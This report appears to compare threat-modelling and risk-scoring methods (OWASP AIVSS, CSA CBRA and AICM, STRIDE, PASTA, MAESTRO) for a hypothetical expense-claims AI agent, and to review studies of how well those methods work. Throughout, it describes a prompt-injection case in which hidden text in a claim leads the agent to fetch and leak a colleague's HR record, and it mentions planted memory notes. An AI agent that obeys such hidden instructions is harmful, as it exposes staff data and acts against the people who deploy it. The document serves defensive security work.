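The first bracket is the difference between 10 and the CVSS score, and the agent's capabilities add part of that difference to the score. An assessor scores each of the ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The expense agent might score as follows, although a few of these judgements are debatable.

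| Factor | The expense agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays up to 500 euros without a person | 1 |
| Tools | Has only two, but one of them moves money | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Emails and receipts influence which tools it uses | 1 |
| Context | Uses a narrow set of information about each claim | 0.5 |
| Unpredictability | May obey a hidden instruction one day and ignore it the next | 1 |
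| Opacity | The log records actions but not the reasons for them | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps notes from one claim to the next | 1 |
| Changing identity | Always uses the same account | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own code or settings | 0 |
| Total | | 5.5 |

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default because a prompt injection is often plain text, so anyone who has read a demonstration can copy it.

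Suppose the team gives the leak of staff records a CVSS score of 7.0. The uplift is 3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.6, so the AIVSS score without safeguards is 8.6. OWASP calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or more "critical".

The mitigation factor is 0.83 for partial safeguards and 0.67 for strong ones. The restricted HR tool lowers the score to 5.8 ("medium") if it counts as a strong safeguard, but only to 7.1 (still "high") if it counts as partial. OWASP reserves "strong" for validated safeguards that work consistently under real conditions, so the team needs test results before it can use the lower score.

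The restriction reduces the expected loss by 95%, but no safeguard can reduce an AIVSS score by more than 33%. OWASP chose this limit because it doubts that any safeguard can anticipate everything an agent might do, and it calls the value provisional until organisations report real data. Strong safeguards lower even a score of 10 to 6.7, so every threat with strong safeguards is rated "medium" or lower, however large the possible loss.

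### How much the score can distinguish

AIVSS tends to push scores together. The stolen payment and the leaked records both depend on the expense agent's autonomy, tools and handling of language, so both get the same ten factor scores, which total 5.5. With that total, the formula before mitigation simplifies to about 5.3 + 0.47 × the CVSS score. Two threats that are two points apart under CVSS end up less than one point apart. The uplift can change the order of threats to different agents, but it leaves these two in their CVSS order.

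OWASP's examples show the same compression. Its ten cases have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, or "low" to "critical". After the uplift, the scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven cases rated "critical" and three "high". OWASP tells teams to treat scores within one band as equal, so a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for first.

It also warns against averaging AIVSS scores because the distance from 5 to 6 does not mean the same as the distance from 9 to 10. The warning is correct, but the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies numbers that have the same problem.

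Assessors may also disagree about the factors. OWASP defines self-modification as an agent's ability to change its goals, tools or code. But in an example about a poisoned document store, it gives an agent the maximum score of 1 for this factor because retrieved text changes the agent's context. By that standard, the expense agent would also score 1 because of its memory, and the leak would score 8.9.

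The factors may be more useful than the score. When the uplift is larger than the original CVSS score, OWASP advises teams to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the underlying flaw, and a team can follow that advice without calculating anything. OWASP is also developing decision trees that would turn a score into a recommended action for a particular organisation.

### Rating the whole system

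The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is a method for rating a whole AI system by what it could do in the worst case. It leaves out the likelihood of an attack, on the grounds that threats change while the consequences of failure stay much the same. The formula is:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The expense agent might score 2 for criticality, because staff could process claims by hand for a while, and 2 for autonomy, because large payments need approval. It scores 3 for permission, because it can order payments and read every staff record, and 2 for impact, because one failure could expose many employees but would not stop the business. The overall score is 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24. Restricting the HR tool might lower permission to 2, impact to 1 and the overall score to 8.

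The published scheme contains mistakes. The Alliance says it uses a five-point scale but defines only three levels. It also scores an agent that can change access rules in live systems at 3, 2, 3 and 3 and gives the total as 48. The product of those scores is 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48.

The Alliance sorts systems into low, medium and high risk but does not state which totals belong in which tier, so a team has to compare its system with the written examples. The closest example to the expense agent is a customer-service chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules, which the Alliance rates as medium risk. The expense agent is probably medium risk too, although its access to every staff record is a reason to be stricter.

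The tier determines how much of the AI Controls Matrix a company applies. A low-risk system gets basic controls, a medium-risk system gets most of the catalogue, and a high-risk system gets every relevant control. This is a sensible way to divide effort among many systems, but it doesn't help the expense agent's team decide whether to fix the HR tool or the payment tool first, because both belong to the same system.

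The Alliance also promotes a scheme that rates models. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes its six headings, which include security, privacy and reliability. The ratings could help the company choose a model provider, but they would not show that the HR tool returns anyone's record.

### 247 control objectives

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, by Alliance research analyst Bregkou (2026), describes the June 2026 release of the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). The catalogue now has 247 control objectives, four more than the first version, in 18 domains. Most domains, such as identity, logging and incident response, are familiar from ordinary security. One domain, Model Security, deals only with AI and has 13 controls, including some for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

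The matrix includes everything in version 4.1 of the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services, so a company that already uses that catalogue can extend its work. In Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, David Ramel thinks the material around the controls matters more than the four additions. The package includes instructions for putting controls in place and for auditors, a questionnaire, and comparisons with other frameworks.

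Five tags on each control help a team find the ones it needs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists them in its description of the first version, and version 1.1 keeps them:

- **Type** distinguishes controls made for AI from more general ones.
- **Ownership** shows which kinds of organisation are responsible.
- **Architectural relevance** shows which parts of the system the control applies to.
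- **Lifecycle** gives the stage, from preparation to retirement.
- **Threat** gives the category of threat, such as data poisoning or insecure plug-ins.

Ownership is divided among five roles. The expense agent's company has two of them, which could confuse a team that expects to have only one.

| Role | In the expense agent |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The outside company that runs the model |
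| Application provider | The company itself, because it built the agent |
| AI customer | The company again, because it buys the use of the model |
| Cloud service provider | Whoever runs the servers |
| Orchestrated service provider | Nobody, unless the company builds the agent on an outside platform |

The tag identifies a type of organisation, so the company still has to name a person. For the HR tool, that should be whoever can change what the tool returns.

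The Alliance recommends four steps: identify the systems to protect, select the controls that apply, put them in place and assess the result. Bregkou says the selection depends on the company's role and systems. A company could therefore complete all four steps without using its list of threats. A threat model gives the team a better reason for selecting a control and a way to notice when it does not stop the threat.

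### One threat, from entry to evidence

In the costliest threat to the expense agent, hidden text in a claim makes the agent fetch a colleague's HR record and put it in a reply. The control objectives that apply in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include AIS-09, on checking inputs, AIS-10, on checking outputs, and AIS-11, on limits for agents. Bregkou also mentions AIS-15, a control on prompt injection.

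AIS-11 fits best because the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." A team can't build or test anything from that alone, so it has to write its own requirement. The table shows the complete record, with invented details.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden text in a claim (flow 1) makes the agent fetch a colleague's record (flows 8 and 9) and send it in a reply (flow 2). Privilege compromise, T3 in OWASP's list. |
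| Rating | Expected loss of 40,000 euros a year |
| Control objective | AIS-11 |
| The company's requirement | The HR tool returns only the claimant's record, whatever record the agent requests. |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the HR tool |
| Test of the tool | Send 200 direct requests for other employees' records. The tool must refuse all of them. |
| Test of the whole agent | Submit 200 claims containing varied hidden instructions. No reply may contain another employee's data. |
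| Evidence | The access rule in the tool's code, dated results of both tests with version numbers, and the log of refused requests |
| Remaining risk | Old notes in memory may contain other employees' details. |

The company's requirement is the most important line because it turns a general objective into something that can pass or fail a test. The first test shows whether the restriction works, and the second may reveal another route to the data, such as the old notes in memory.

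The evidence has to cover more than one day. The access rule shows how the tool should behave, the tests show how it behaved when they were run, and the log shows what happened between tests. An auditor who sees only the rule cannot tell whether the company ever enabled it.

### Passing an audit with the path still open

Suppose the company stops at the general objective. In the first audit step for AIS-11, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that the agent's roles, permitted actions and interfaces have been defined, documented and approved. The company produces an approved document stating that the expense agent may look up staff records through the HR tool. The document is accurate and satisfies that step, but it also permits the leak because it doesn't specify whose records the agent may look up.

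A company could have the same problem with AIS-09. Auditors check that the company has documented its input filter, keeps it up to date, regularly tests it with simulated attacks and reviews how well it works. None of the six audit steps sets a maximum share of attacks that may get through. Suppose a well-run filter catches 80% of hidden instructions. Four of the 20 malicious claims a year still reach the agent. With the earlier rates, the expected loss from leaked records falls from 40,000 to 8,000 euros a year, which is still four times the loss that remains if the company restricts the HR tool instead.

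The company might also tell the model, in the agent's standing instructions, never to reveal a colleague's record. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reject this approach, warning that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend limiting each query to what the user is allowed to see and filtering the results before they reach the model. The restricted HR tool does the first of these.

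More detailed controls help only if the permissions behind them are right. FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, a control for financial companies, recommends alerts when an agent tries to reach something it isn't authorised to use. The expense agent is authorised to read every staff record, so reading a colleague's record wouldn't trigger this alert. FINOS also recommends regular reviews of privileges and alerts for unusual patterns of use. A usage alert might catch an agent that fetched 300 records for one claim, but probably not one that fetched two. A reviewer who asked why the agent needs every staff record would find the underlying problem, which is that its permissions are too broad.

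The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and to check that developers model AI-specific threats, including prompt injection and leaks through a model's output. It suggests completed threat models as evidence and gives STRIDE and PASTA as examples, although it publishes its own framework, MAESTRO. But a completed threat model shows only that the team did the exercise. To learn whether the exercise helped, the auditor has to pick a serious threat from the model and trace it to a test result.

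### The questionnaire and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the matrix into 320 questions, which a company can answer about itself or send to a supplier. The expense agent's company could use the questionnaire to ask the model provider about things the company cannot inspect itself, such as how the provider protects its training data and who can read customers' prompts.

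Companies can then join the Alliance's assurance programme, STAR for AI, at two levels. For Level 1, a company submits its own answers to the STAR registry. For Level 2, it gets a certificate after a third-party audit. Bregkou presents the levels as successive steps.

A Level 1 entry lets a customer compare companies' answers and hold each company to what it said, but its accuracy depends on how honest the company is and how well it understands its own systems. The expense agent's team might truthfully answer that it has set limits for its agents without knowing what the HR tool returns. A Level 2 auditor adds an independent check, but could accept the same approved document unless someone tests the tool.

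A customer should also check what a certificate covers. A certificate that covers only a provider's model and servers provides no assurance about an expense agent that another company built on them.

In April 2026, the Alliance launched an annex on catastrophic risks such as loss of human oversight. Williams (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches AI risk initiative*, reports that the annex will extend both AICM and STAR for AI.

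### What the mapping percentages measure

Many companies already follow other standards, so the Alliance compared each of the 247 AICM controls with five other frameworks or pairs of frameworks. The table gives Bregkou's figures. "No gap" means the other framework covers the AICM control, and "full gap" means it does not.

| Framework | What it is | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
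| BSI AIC4 | German government criteria for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard for managing AI | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | Certification for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | European Union law | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | US guidance on AI risk | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

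Every row adds up to 247, so the percentages are shares of AICM's controls. The 20% for the EU AI Act means that the Act fully covers 50 of those controls, not that a company using AICM meets 20% of the Act. That figure would require a count of the Act's obligations that AICM covers. A law with ten obligations could match at most a small part of AICM's 247 controls, even if AICM covered all ten.

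The direction matters when a company plans its work. As Bregkou says, a company that already meets AIC4 can reasonably expect to have little left to do for AICM. But she also cites the 59% for ISO/IEC 42001 when she recommends AICM to companies seeking certification under that standard. AICM may well help them, since its controls are more specific than the standard's requirements, but the 59% is not evidence that it would, because it does not show how many of those requirements AICM would satisfy.

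A low figure does not make a framework weak either. Bregkou says the NIST documents have gaps because they deal with managing AI risk and leave matters such as data-centre security to other guidance. AIUC-1 omits 104 of the Alliance's controls, but it deliberately leaves 97 of them to general security standards. The other seven include the control on prompt injection and one on testing a company's response to AI incidents.

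The Alliance rates AIUC-1's alignment as "high" and the EU AI Act's as "moderate", even though the Act has a smaller share of full gaps. Bregkou attributes this to AIUC-1's similarity to AICM in its approach to security, so the label depends partly on judgement as well as on the gap counts.

The counts give every control equal weight. A framework could match 246 controls and lack only the one that would have protected the HR records. The percentages also don't show whether a company has put a control in place or whether it works.

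### Testing and enforcement between audits

The Alliance asks for independent audits at least once a year, and again after significant changes. An agent's tools can change much faster than that, as the postmark-mcp package did.

Red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, can provide some testing between audits. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, from the Alliance and OWASP's AI Exchange project, covers red teaming for agents. According to OWASP, it includes test requirements and report templates for 12 categories of threat, among them permission escalation, memory poisoning and supply-chain attacks. For the expense agent, permission escalation would lead testers to the HR tool, and memory poisoning would lead them to the hotel's planted note. The results could be evidence for AIS-09 and AIS-10, since auditors look for regular red teaming under both.

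Tests can only find a problem, so the running system needs a control that stops it. OWASP's Agent Control Standard deals with such controls. It was at version 0.1 in September 2026, so a company should expect it to change and should not base a safeguard on it alone. A company can restrict the HR tool without waiting for a standard, because the restriction is an ordinary access check in code.

OWASP gives a policy engineer the job of translating an AIVSS assessment into limits on tools, memory and autonomy. To keep those limits current, it recommends a new assessment whenever the company adds a tool, model or memory store. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recalculating CBRA scores after material changes and when a supplier's contract comes up for renewal.

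Each time the HR tool refuses a request for a colleague's record, the log shows that the restriction worked and that the agent may have obeyed a hidden instruction. A month with no refusals is harder to interpret, because there may have been no attacks or the restriction may have been off. The company can test whether the restriction is on by sending the tool a forbidden request every week and checking that the refusal appears in the log.

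## What studies show about how well these methods find threats

Testing the HR tool every week shows whether one restriction still works, but it can't reveal a threat the team never thought of. To measure how many threats a method misses, researchers ask people to apply it to a system, then compare the threats they find with a reference list for that system.

### How to score a threat model

Suppose an expert has listed 40 threats to the expense agent. A team works for five hours and reports 25 threats, of which 20 are on the expert's list. With these invented figures, the team scores as follows:

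| Measure | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the listed threats that the team found | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Precision | Share of the team's findings that are correct | 20 of 25, or 80% |
| Productivity | Correct threats per hour | 4 |
| Agreement | How far separate analysts reach the same findings | Unknown until a second team tries |

A team can raise its recall by reporting every threat it can think of, but its precision will probably fall. Low recall is usually worse, because a reviewer can check and delete a wrong finding but can't check a threat the team never wrote down.

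All of this depends on the reference list. If the expert takes the 40 threats from a catalogue that omits prompt injection, a team that also omits it does not get a lower score.

### Student teams and a newspaper system

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen say they were the first people outside Microsoft to measure how well STRIDE worked, though the company had used it for years. Over three years of a university course, 57 master's students applied STRIDE-per-element to a system for publishing digital newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of 12 threat trees.

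In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version with no security safeguards. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied, then marked the reports separately. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed. That is good agreement between markers, but it doesn't show whether two teams would find the same threats.

Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. The teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and scored lower on all three measures, with precision of 76%, recall of 31% and productivity of 0.5 threats an hour. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty in the first two years, and they did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

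Results varied widely around the averages. Three teams analysed the part of the system that readers and advertisers use, and found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats, for recall of 25%, 63% and 96%. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more.

Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most missed threats and saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. This suggests that a second team would help. If two teams each find 36% of the threats and miss threats independently, together they find 1 − 0.64² = 59%. The gain would be smaller if some threats are hard for everyone to find.

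The 36% is also a share of STRIDE's own catalogue, because a finding counted as correct only if it matched an entry there. Reporting a real threat outside the catalogue would have lowered a student's precision. Recall of all possible threats may therefore be even lower.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that STRIDE helped, but one observation suggests it might have. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as preliminary. The teams also knew the system better by then, which could explain some of the change.

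### Comparing two versions of STRIDE

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction in a controlled experiment. They randomly grouped 110 master's students into 27 teams, and each team used one variant on a home-monitoring system. The students had four hours of lectures and a four-hour supervised lab. Mbaka and Tuma later repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly in pairs, but did not measure recall.

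| | Per element, 2018 | Per interaction, 2018 | Per element, 2022 | Per interaction, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Recall | 62% | 49% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Only the difference in recall is statistically significant, and it favours the simpler variant. This is a little surprising, since per-interaction analysis considers how parts of a system work together. The per-interaction teams drew larger diagrams and had more complicated reference material, which may have slowed them down. A wider scope therefore doesn't guarantee more findings, which matters for agents because their dangers often arise between components.

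In the repeat experiment, the productivity ranking of the variants reversed. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning they differed by at most 0.5 correct threats an hour and 5 percentage points of precision. The test did not show equivalence, and they concluded that the variants are not equivalent. The data don't support that conclusion, because results from 22 teams are too sparse to settle the question either way.

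In the doctoral thesis *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, Tuma (2021) reports that a finding in the 2018 experiment had to be in the right place on the diagram and in the right category to count. This rule would cause problems when analysing an AI agent, because a team could describe the hidden instruction in a hotel receipt perfectly and still get no credit if they filed it under spoofing and the marker expected elevation of privilege.

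### Threats that matter to the business

The number of threats a method finds doesn't show how serious they are. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk from the start instead of at the end. According to Tuma's preprint, 15 practitioners from two automotive organisations took part, and each organisation had one team per method. The methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones.

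This supports PASTA's main idea, that a team should decide early which losses matter. But PASTA was not tested, there were only four teams, and Tuma helped develop eSTRIDE. An earlier paper on a single company, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), also shows how much results can depend on how researchers mark the threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers gave both teams perfect precision, although 15 of the STRIDE team's threats lacked the detail needed to judge them. If those 15 had counted as wrong, STRIDE's precision would have been 12 out of 27, or 44%.

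Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees, which PASTA uses in stage 6, with misuse cases (written accounts of how someone could abuse a function) in an experiment with 63 students, as described by Scandariato and colleagues. The results suggest that attack trees may lead people to identify more threats, but the experimenters did not check whether those threats were correct.

All of these studies dealt with conventional software in which no language model chose the next step, so their recall figures can't be applied to the expense agent.

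### Systems that contain language models

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a system much closer to the expense agent. A company uses the system, which relies partly on language models, to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. The researchers applied three methods that others had designed for AI systems. None was PASTA, an OWASP list or MAESTRO, though one organises its threats with STRIDE.

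For a reference, they used the 2025 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10, nine of whose ten categories applied to the system.

| Method | Categories covered | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework, based on STRIDE | 3 of 9 | Information disclosure, poisoning, unbounded consumption |
| ADMIn, organised around attacks on data, models and inputs | 4 of 9 | The same three and prompt injection |
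| ThreatFinderAI, the asset-centred method with a searchable threat database | 4 of 9 | The same three and prompt injection |

None of the methods found excessive agency, supply-chain weaknesses, improper output handling, system prompt leakage or misinformation. Excessive agency is the most worrying omission for a tool-using agent, because the expense agent's most damaging threat comes from an HR tool that returns too much data. Evidently, even a method made for AI can miss threats that arise when software takes actions.

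The comparison is a limited test because nobody attacked the system, so a missing category may have posed no real danger there. The answer key also rules out a fair test of OWASP, since a team that just copied the LLM Top 10 would score nine out of nine. Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest after reading a summary of the results, but they had not used the methods themselves.

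*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a better answer key, a total of 70 flaws deliberately built into two applications for security practice. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, and to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on the language model GPT-5. An expert then decided which flaws the generated threats covered.

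| Flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (60) | 39 (65%) | 55 (92%) |
| AI customer support (10) | 0 | 10 (100%) |
| All (70) | 39 (56%) | 65 (93%) |

Microsoft's tool missed every flaw in the AI customer support, which fits the view that people seldom think of AI threats when they use STRIDE's categories. But the tool listed threats automatically, and a person using STRIDE might have thought of some that it missed.

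ThreMoLIA's advantage is also smaller than it looks in the table. Its best result on one application combines two configurations that received extra documentation. With only the basic inputs, it covered 53 of the 70 flaws, or 76%. Adamov and colleagues also did not count false positives, so a tool that listed every flaw known to security engineers would have scored 100%. They renamed the applications in case GPT-5 had learned about them in training, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

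ThreMoLIA draws on STRIDE, OWASP's lists and other catalogues, so its result gives some support to combining STRIDE with a list of AI threats. The result can't show how much the list contributed, because the two tools also differ in almost every other way.

### Language models as analysts

Other researchers have tested whether language models can do parts of threat modelling. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories, and the highest accuracy was 72%. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tried 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling. Both studies tested how well models label threats, which matters less than finding them.

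*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* comes closer to testing the ability to find threats. It tested three models on 24 system descriptions with a total of 745 known threats. The models produced plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but their analysis was less deep and reliable than an expert's. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3, which newer models have overtaken, so the scores are probably out of date.

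### The evidence for each method

In a controlled comparison, separate groups use different methods on the same task. A case application uses one method on one system, without a comparison. An expert endorsement is an informed opinion that a method works. The table shows which of these kinds of evidence exist for each of the four methods.

| Method | Controlled comparison | Case application | Expert endorsement |
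|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Yes, between versions of STRIDE and on conventional software | Yes, including systems built on language models | Yes, from Microsoft |
| PASTA | None found for the whole method | An online bank; for agents, only the similar method MATRA | Yes, mainly from its creators |
| OWASP's lists and threat guide | None found | Yes, often alongside another method | Yes, from more than 100 contributors to the Agentic Top 10 |
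| MAESTRO | None found | Yes, several on agents | Yes, from OWASP, which shares a contributor with it |

STRIDE has the best evidence, but it is limited because the experiments compared STRIDE with versions of itself and had no group working without a method. The results can help a team choose a version, but they can't show that STRIDE works better than unstructured discussion. Microsoft has endorsed STRIDE, and Shostack wrote in 2008 that the company's methods had been effective at finding design flaws, but Scandariato and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published figures.

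Case applications can show that a method is usable, and some include real tests. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reports attacks on a small language model in a test environment before and after safeguards were added. The overall success rate of the attacks fell from 80% to 15%. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the method finds more threats than another would. The paper also acknowledges that different assessors might rate the same risks differently.

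*ASTRIDE* (2025), which adapts STRIDE to agents, compares its features with those of other tools in a table, but the table doesn't show what analysts find with each tool. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to applications built on language models and adds OWASP categories where they fit. This shows that the two can be used together but doesn't measure what either contributes.

Claims about MAESTRO go well beyond what has been tested. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP's lists don't cover an agent's reasoning and autonomy, then applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a network. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) also starts from the claim that traditional frameworks are often inadequate for agents. The claim may well be right, since the incidents involving Copilot, GitHub and OpenAI also support it. But using MAESTRO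 successfully doesn't show that a team using STRIDE or an OWASP list would have missed the same threats.

No published trial appears to have given the same agent to separate teams using the four methods.

### A trial that would settle it

The existing studies already contain most of the parts. Tuma and Scandariato assigned teams at random, and Adamov and colleagues used systems with known flaws. A trial on agents could combine them like this:

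1. **Build a working agent.** The expense agent would do, with fake money and invented staff records. Splitting it into one agent that reads claims and another that pays them would allow the trial to include delegation.
2. **Plant about 30 weaknesses.** Four could come from each of the six problems that incidents have exposed, such as false memories and tools that change. Another six could be conventional, such as a key left in a settings file. People with no stake in any method should choose them from real incidents, because taking them from OWASP's list would hand OWASP the win.
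3. **Check that every weakness is real.** Testers attack the agent repeatedly, since one failed attempt proves little. For harm without an attacker, they run ordinary claims until the failure appears.
4. **Assign teams at random.** Four groups use STRIDE, PASTA, OWASP's material or MAESTRO. A fifth gets only Shostack's four questions. All receive the same documents and the same hours of training.
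5. **Hide the method from the markers.** Someone rewrites the findings in a common format. Two markers then judge whether each one identifies the cause and the place, and ignore its category or layer.
6. **Test the unexpected findings.** If a team reports something that nobody planted, testers try it. If it works, it joins the reference list for every team.

The last step avoids the main flaw in the newspaper study, where a real threat outside the catalogue could only count as a mistake. The organisers should also report recall weighted by likely loss, so that finding the leak of staff records counts for more than finding the theft of 450 euros. They could then add each team's three preferred safeguards to the agent and repeat the attacks, because a team might find fewer threats than another and still prevent more damage.

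The time limit could determine the result. In four hours, a team could probably answer OWASP's six questions and go through the threats, while a PASTA team might not reach its attack trees. Running the trial once with four hours and once with several days would show whether the longer process is worth the effort.

Sample size is the biggest obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)² teams, where *s* is the standard deviation of recall between teams and *d* is the size of the difference. In the newspaper study, *s* was 25 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 25 points would take 16 teams per group, or 80 teams for five groups. Detecting the 13 points that separated the two versions of STRIDE would take about 60 per group, or 300 teams. Using teams with more similar skills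 would reduce these numbers, but comparing every pair of groups would increase them.

A smaller trial could still be useful if half the teams used STRIDE alone and the other half used STRIDE with OWASP's agentic threat list. Detecting a 25-point difference would take 32 teams, only five more than Tuma and Scandariato recruited from two years of a university course.

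## Choosing and combining methods for a given system

Until someone runs such a trial, a team has to choose methods by what they cover and what the team needs from the result. It can make most of this choice by answering five questions.

### Five questions, in order

| Question | Answer | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What decision must the threat model serve? | Design review | STRIDE with an OWASP list | They tie threats to parts the team can still change |
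| | Release | PASTA's later stages | They end in tested attack paths and a ranking |
| | Audit | AICM, after a method that finds threats | Auditors check controls and evidence |
| | Insurance | PASTA | It yields frequencies and amounts |
| 2. What can the system do? | Only answer questions | OWASP LLM Top 10 | It covers leaks, false answers and prompt injection |
| | Act through tools | OWASP agentic threat list | It names the ways tools and privileges go wrong |
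| | Remember | The same list, with MAESTRO's layers | A planted note passes through several layers before it does harm |
| | Talk to other agents | MAESTRO | Huang designed it for groups of agents |
| 3. Who controls the model and the tools? | The company | STRIDE on each tool | The company can build checks into its own tools |
| | Suppliers | MAESTRO's layers and the AICM questionnaire | They show what to ask the suppliers |
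| 4. What loss is at stake? | Small and reversible | A diagram and one list | Further analysis would cost more than it saves |
| | Large | PASTA's attack trees | They show which safeguard blocks the whole path |
| 5. What time and skill are available? | An afternoon, little experience | OWASP's six questions | People can answer them without learning a method |
| | Several days, security staff | STRIDE and PASTA | Broad categories suit people who already know many attacks |

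Time is the last consideration because a team that starts with it will pick the quickest method, and may discover later that the result is no use to its auditor or insurer.

An expected loss is not enough to set an insurance limit. In the invented PASTA figures, leaked staff records cost the expense agent's company an average of 40,000 euros a year, but each leak costs 100,000, so a policy that paid up to 40,000 euros would not fully cover even one leak. If leaks happen independently, there would be two or more in about 6% of years, and in those years even a limit of 100,000 euros would be too low.

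Control over the model and tools matters because suppliers can change them without warning. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera warn that updates to models, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after it is finished.

Josh Beck, a security architect at the software company SAS, suggests marking two kinds of tool on the diagram. A "parameter-only" tool, such as one that lists emails, needs just a name and some inputs. An "instruction-enabled" tool also sends the model text about how to use it, so whoever owns the tool can steer the model. The distinction is useful but limited, because the emails returned by the parameter-only tool in his example may also contain hidden instructions.

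A team can decide how much analysis a loss justifies by comparing the cost of the analysis with the expected loss. Suppose three people spend two days on attack trees, at a cost of 3,000 euros. That is worthwhile if leaked records are expected to cost 40,000 euros a year, but not if the only expected loss is 450 euros a year from stolen payments. This comparison doesn't work when someone could be injured or the damage is permanent. In those cases, the team should list the actions the agent must never take and block them outside the model, regardless of the estimated loss.

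If a team has spare people, it should have two groups look for threats separately, because single teams missed so many in the student experiments with STRIDE.

### Four systems, four choices

| System | Main method | Supplement | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering bot with no tools | OWASP LLM Top 10 | A small STRIDE diagram | Agentic threat list, MAESTRO, PASTA |
| Expense agent | STRIDE at trust boundaries, with OWASP's agentic threats as prompts | PASTA for staff records and planted notes; MAESTRO's layers as a check | Threats from other agents; attack trees for single stolen payments |
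| Coding agent with shell access | PASTA's attack trees | OWASP's agentic threats; MAESTRO's infrastructure layer | STRIDE on every internal flow; lists of forbidden commands |
| Agents of several firms trading with one another | MAESTRO | STRIDE on messages between firms; OWASP's multi-agent threats; PASTA for the largest loss | The inside of other firms' systems |

Suppose the question-answering bot uses a set of documents to answer employees' questions about the company's travel policy. Ghosh and colleagues leave out threats to tool calls when a system can't call tools, and most of the agentic list doesn't apply here for the same reason. They also separate attacks by users from attacks on users. A user might try to get harmful content out of the bot, while an outsider might plant a document that puts a phishing link in the answer an honest employee receives. There is no need to test whether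 users can steal their own data. The STRIDE diagram raises two more questions: who can edit the documents, and can the bot show employees a document they could not open themselves?

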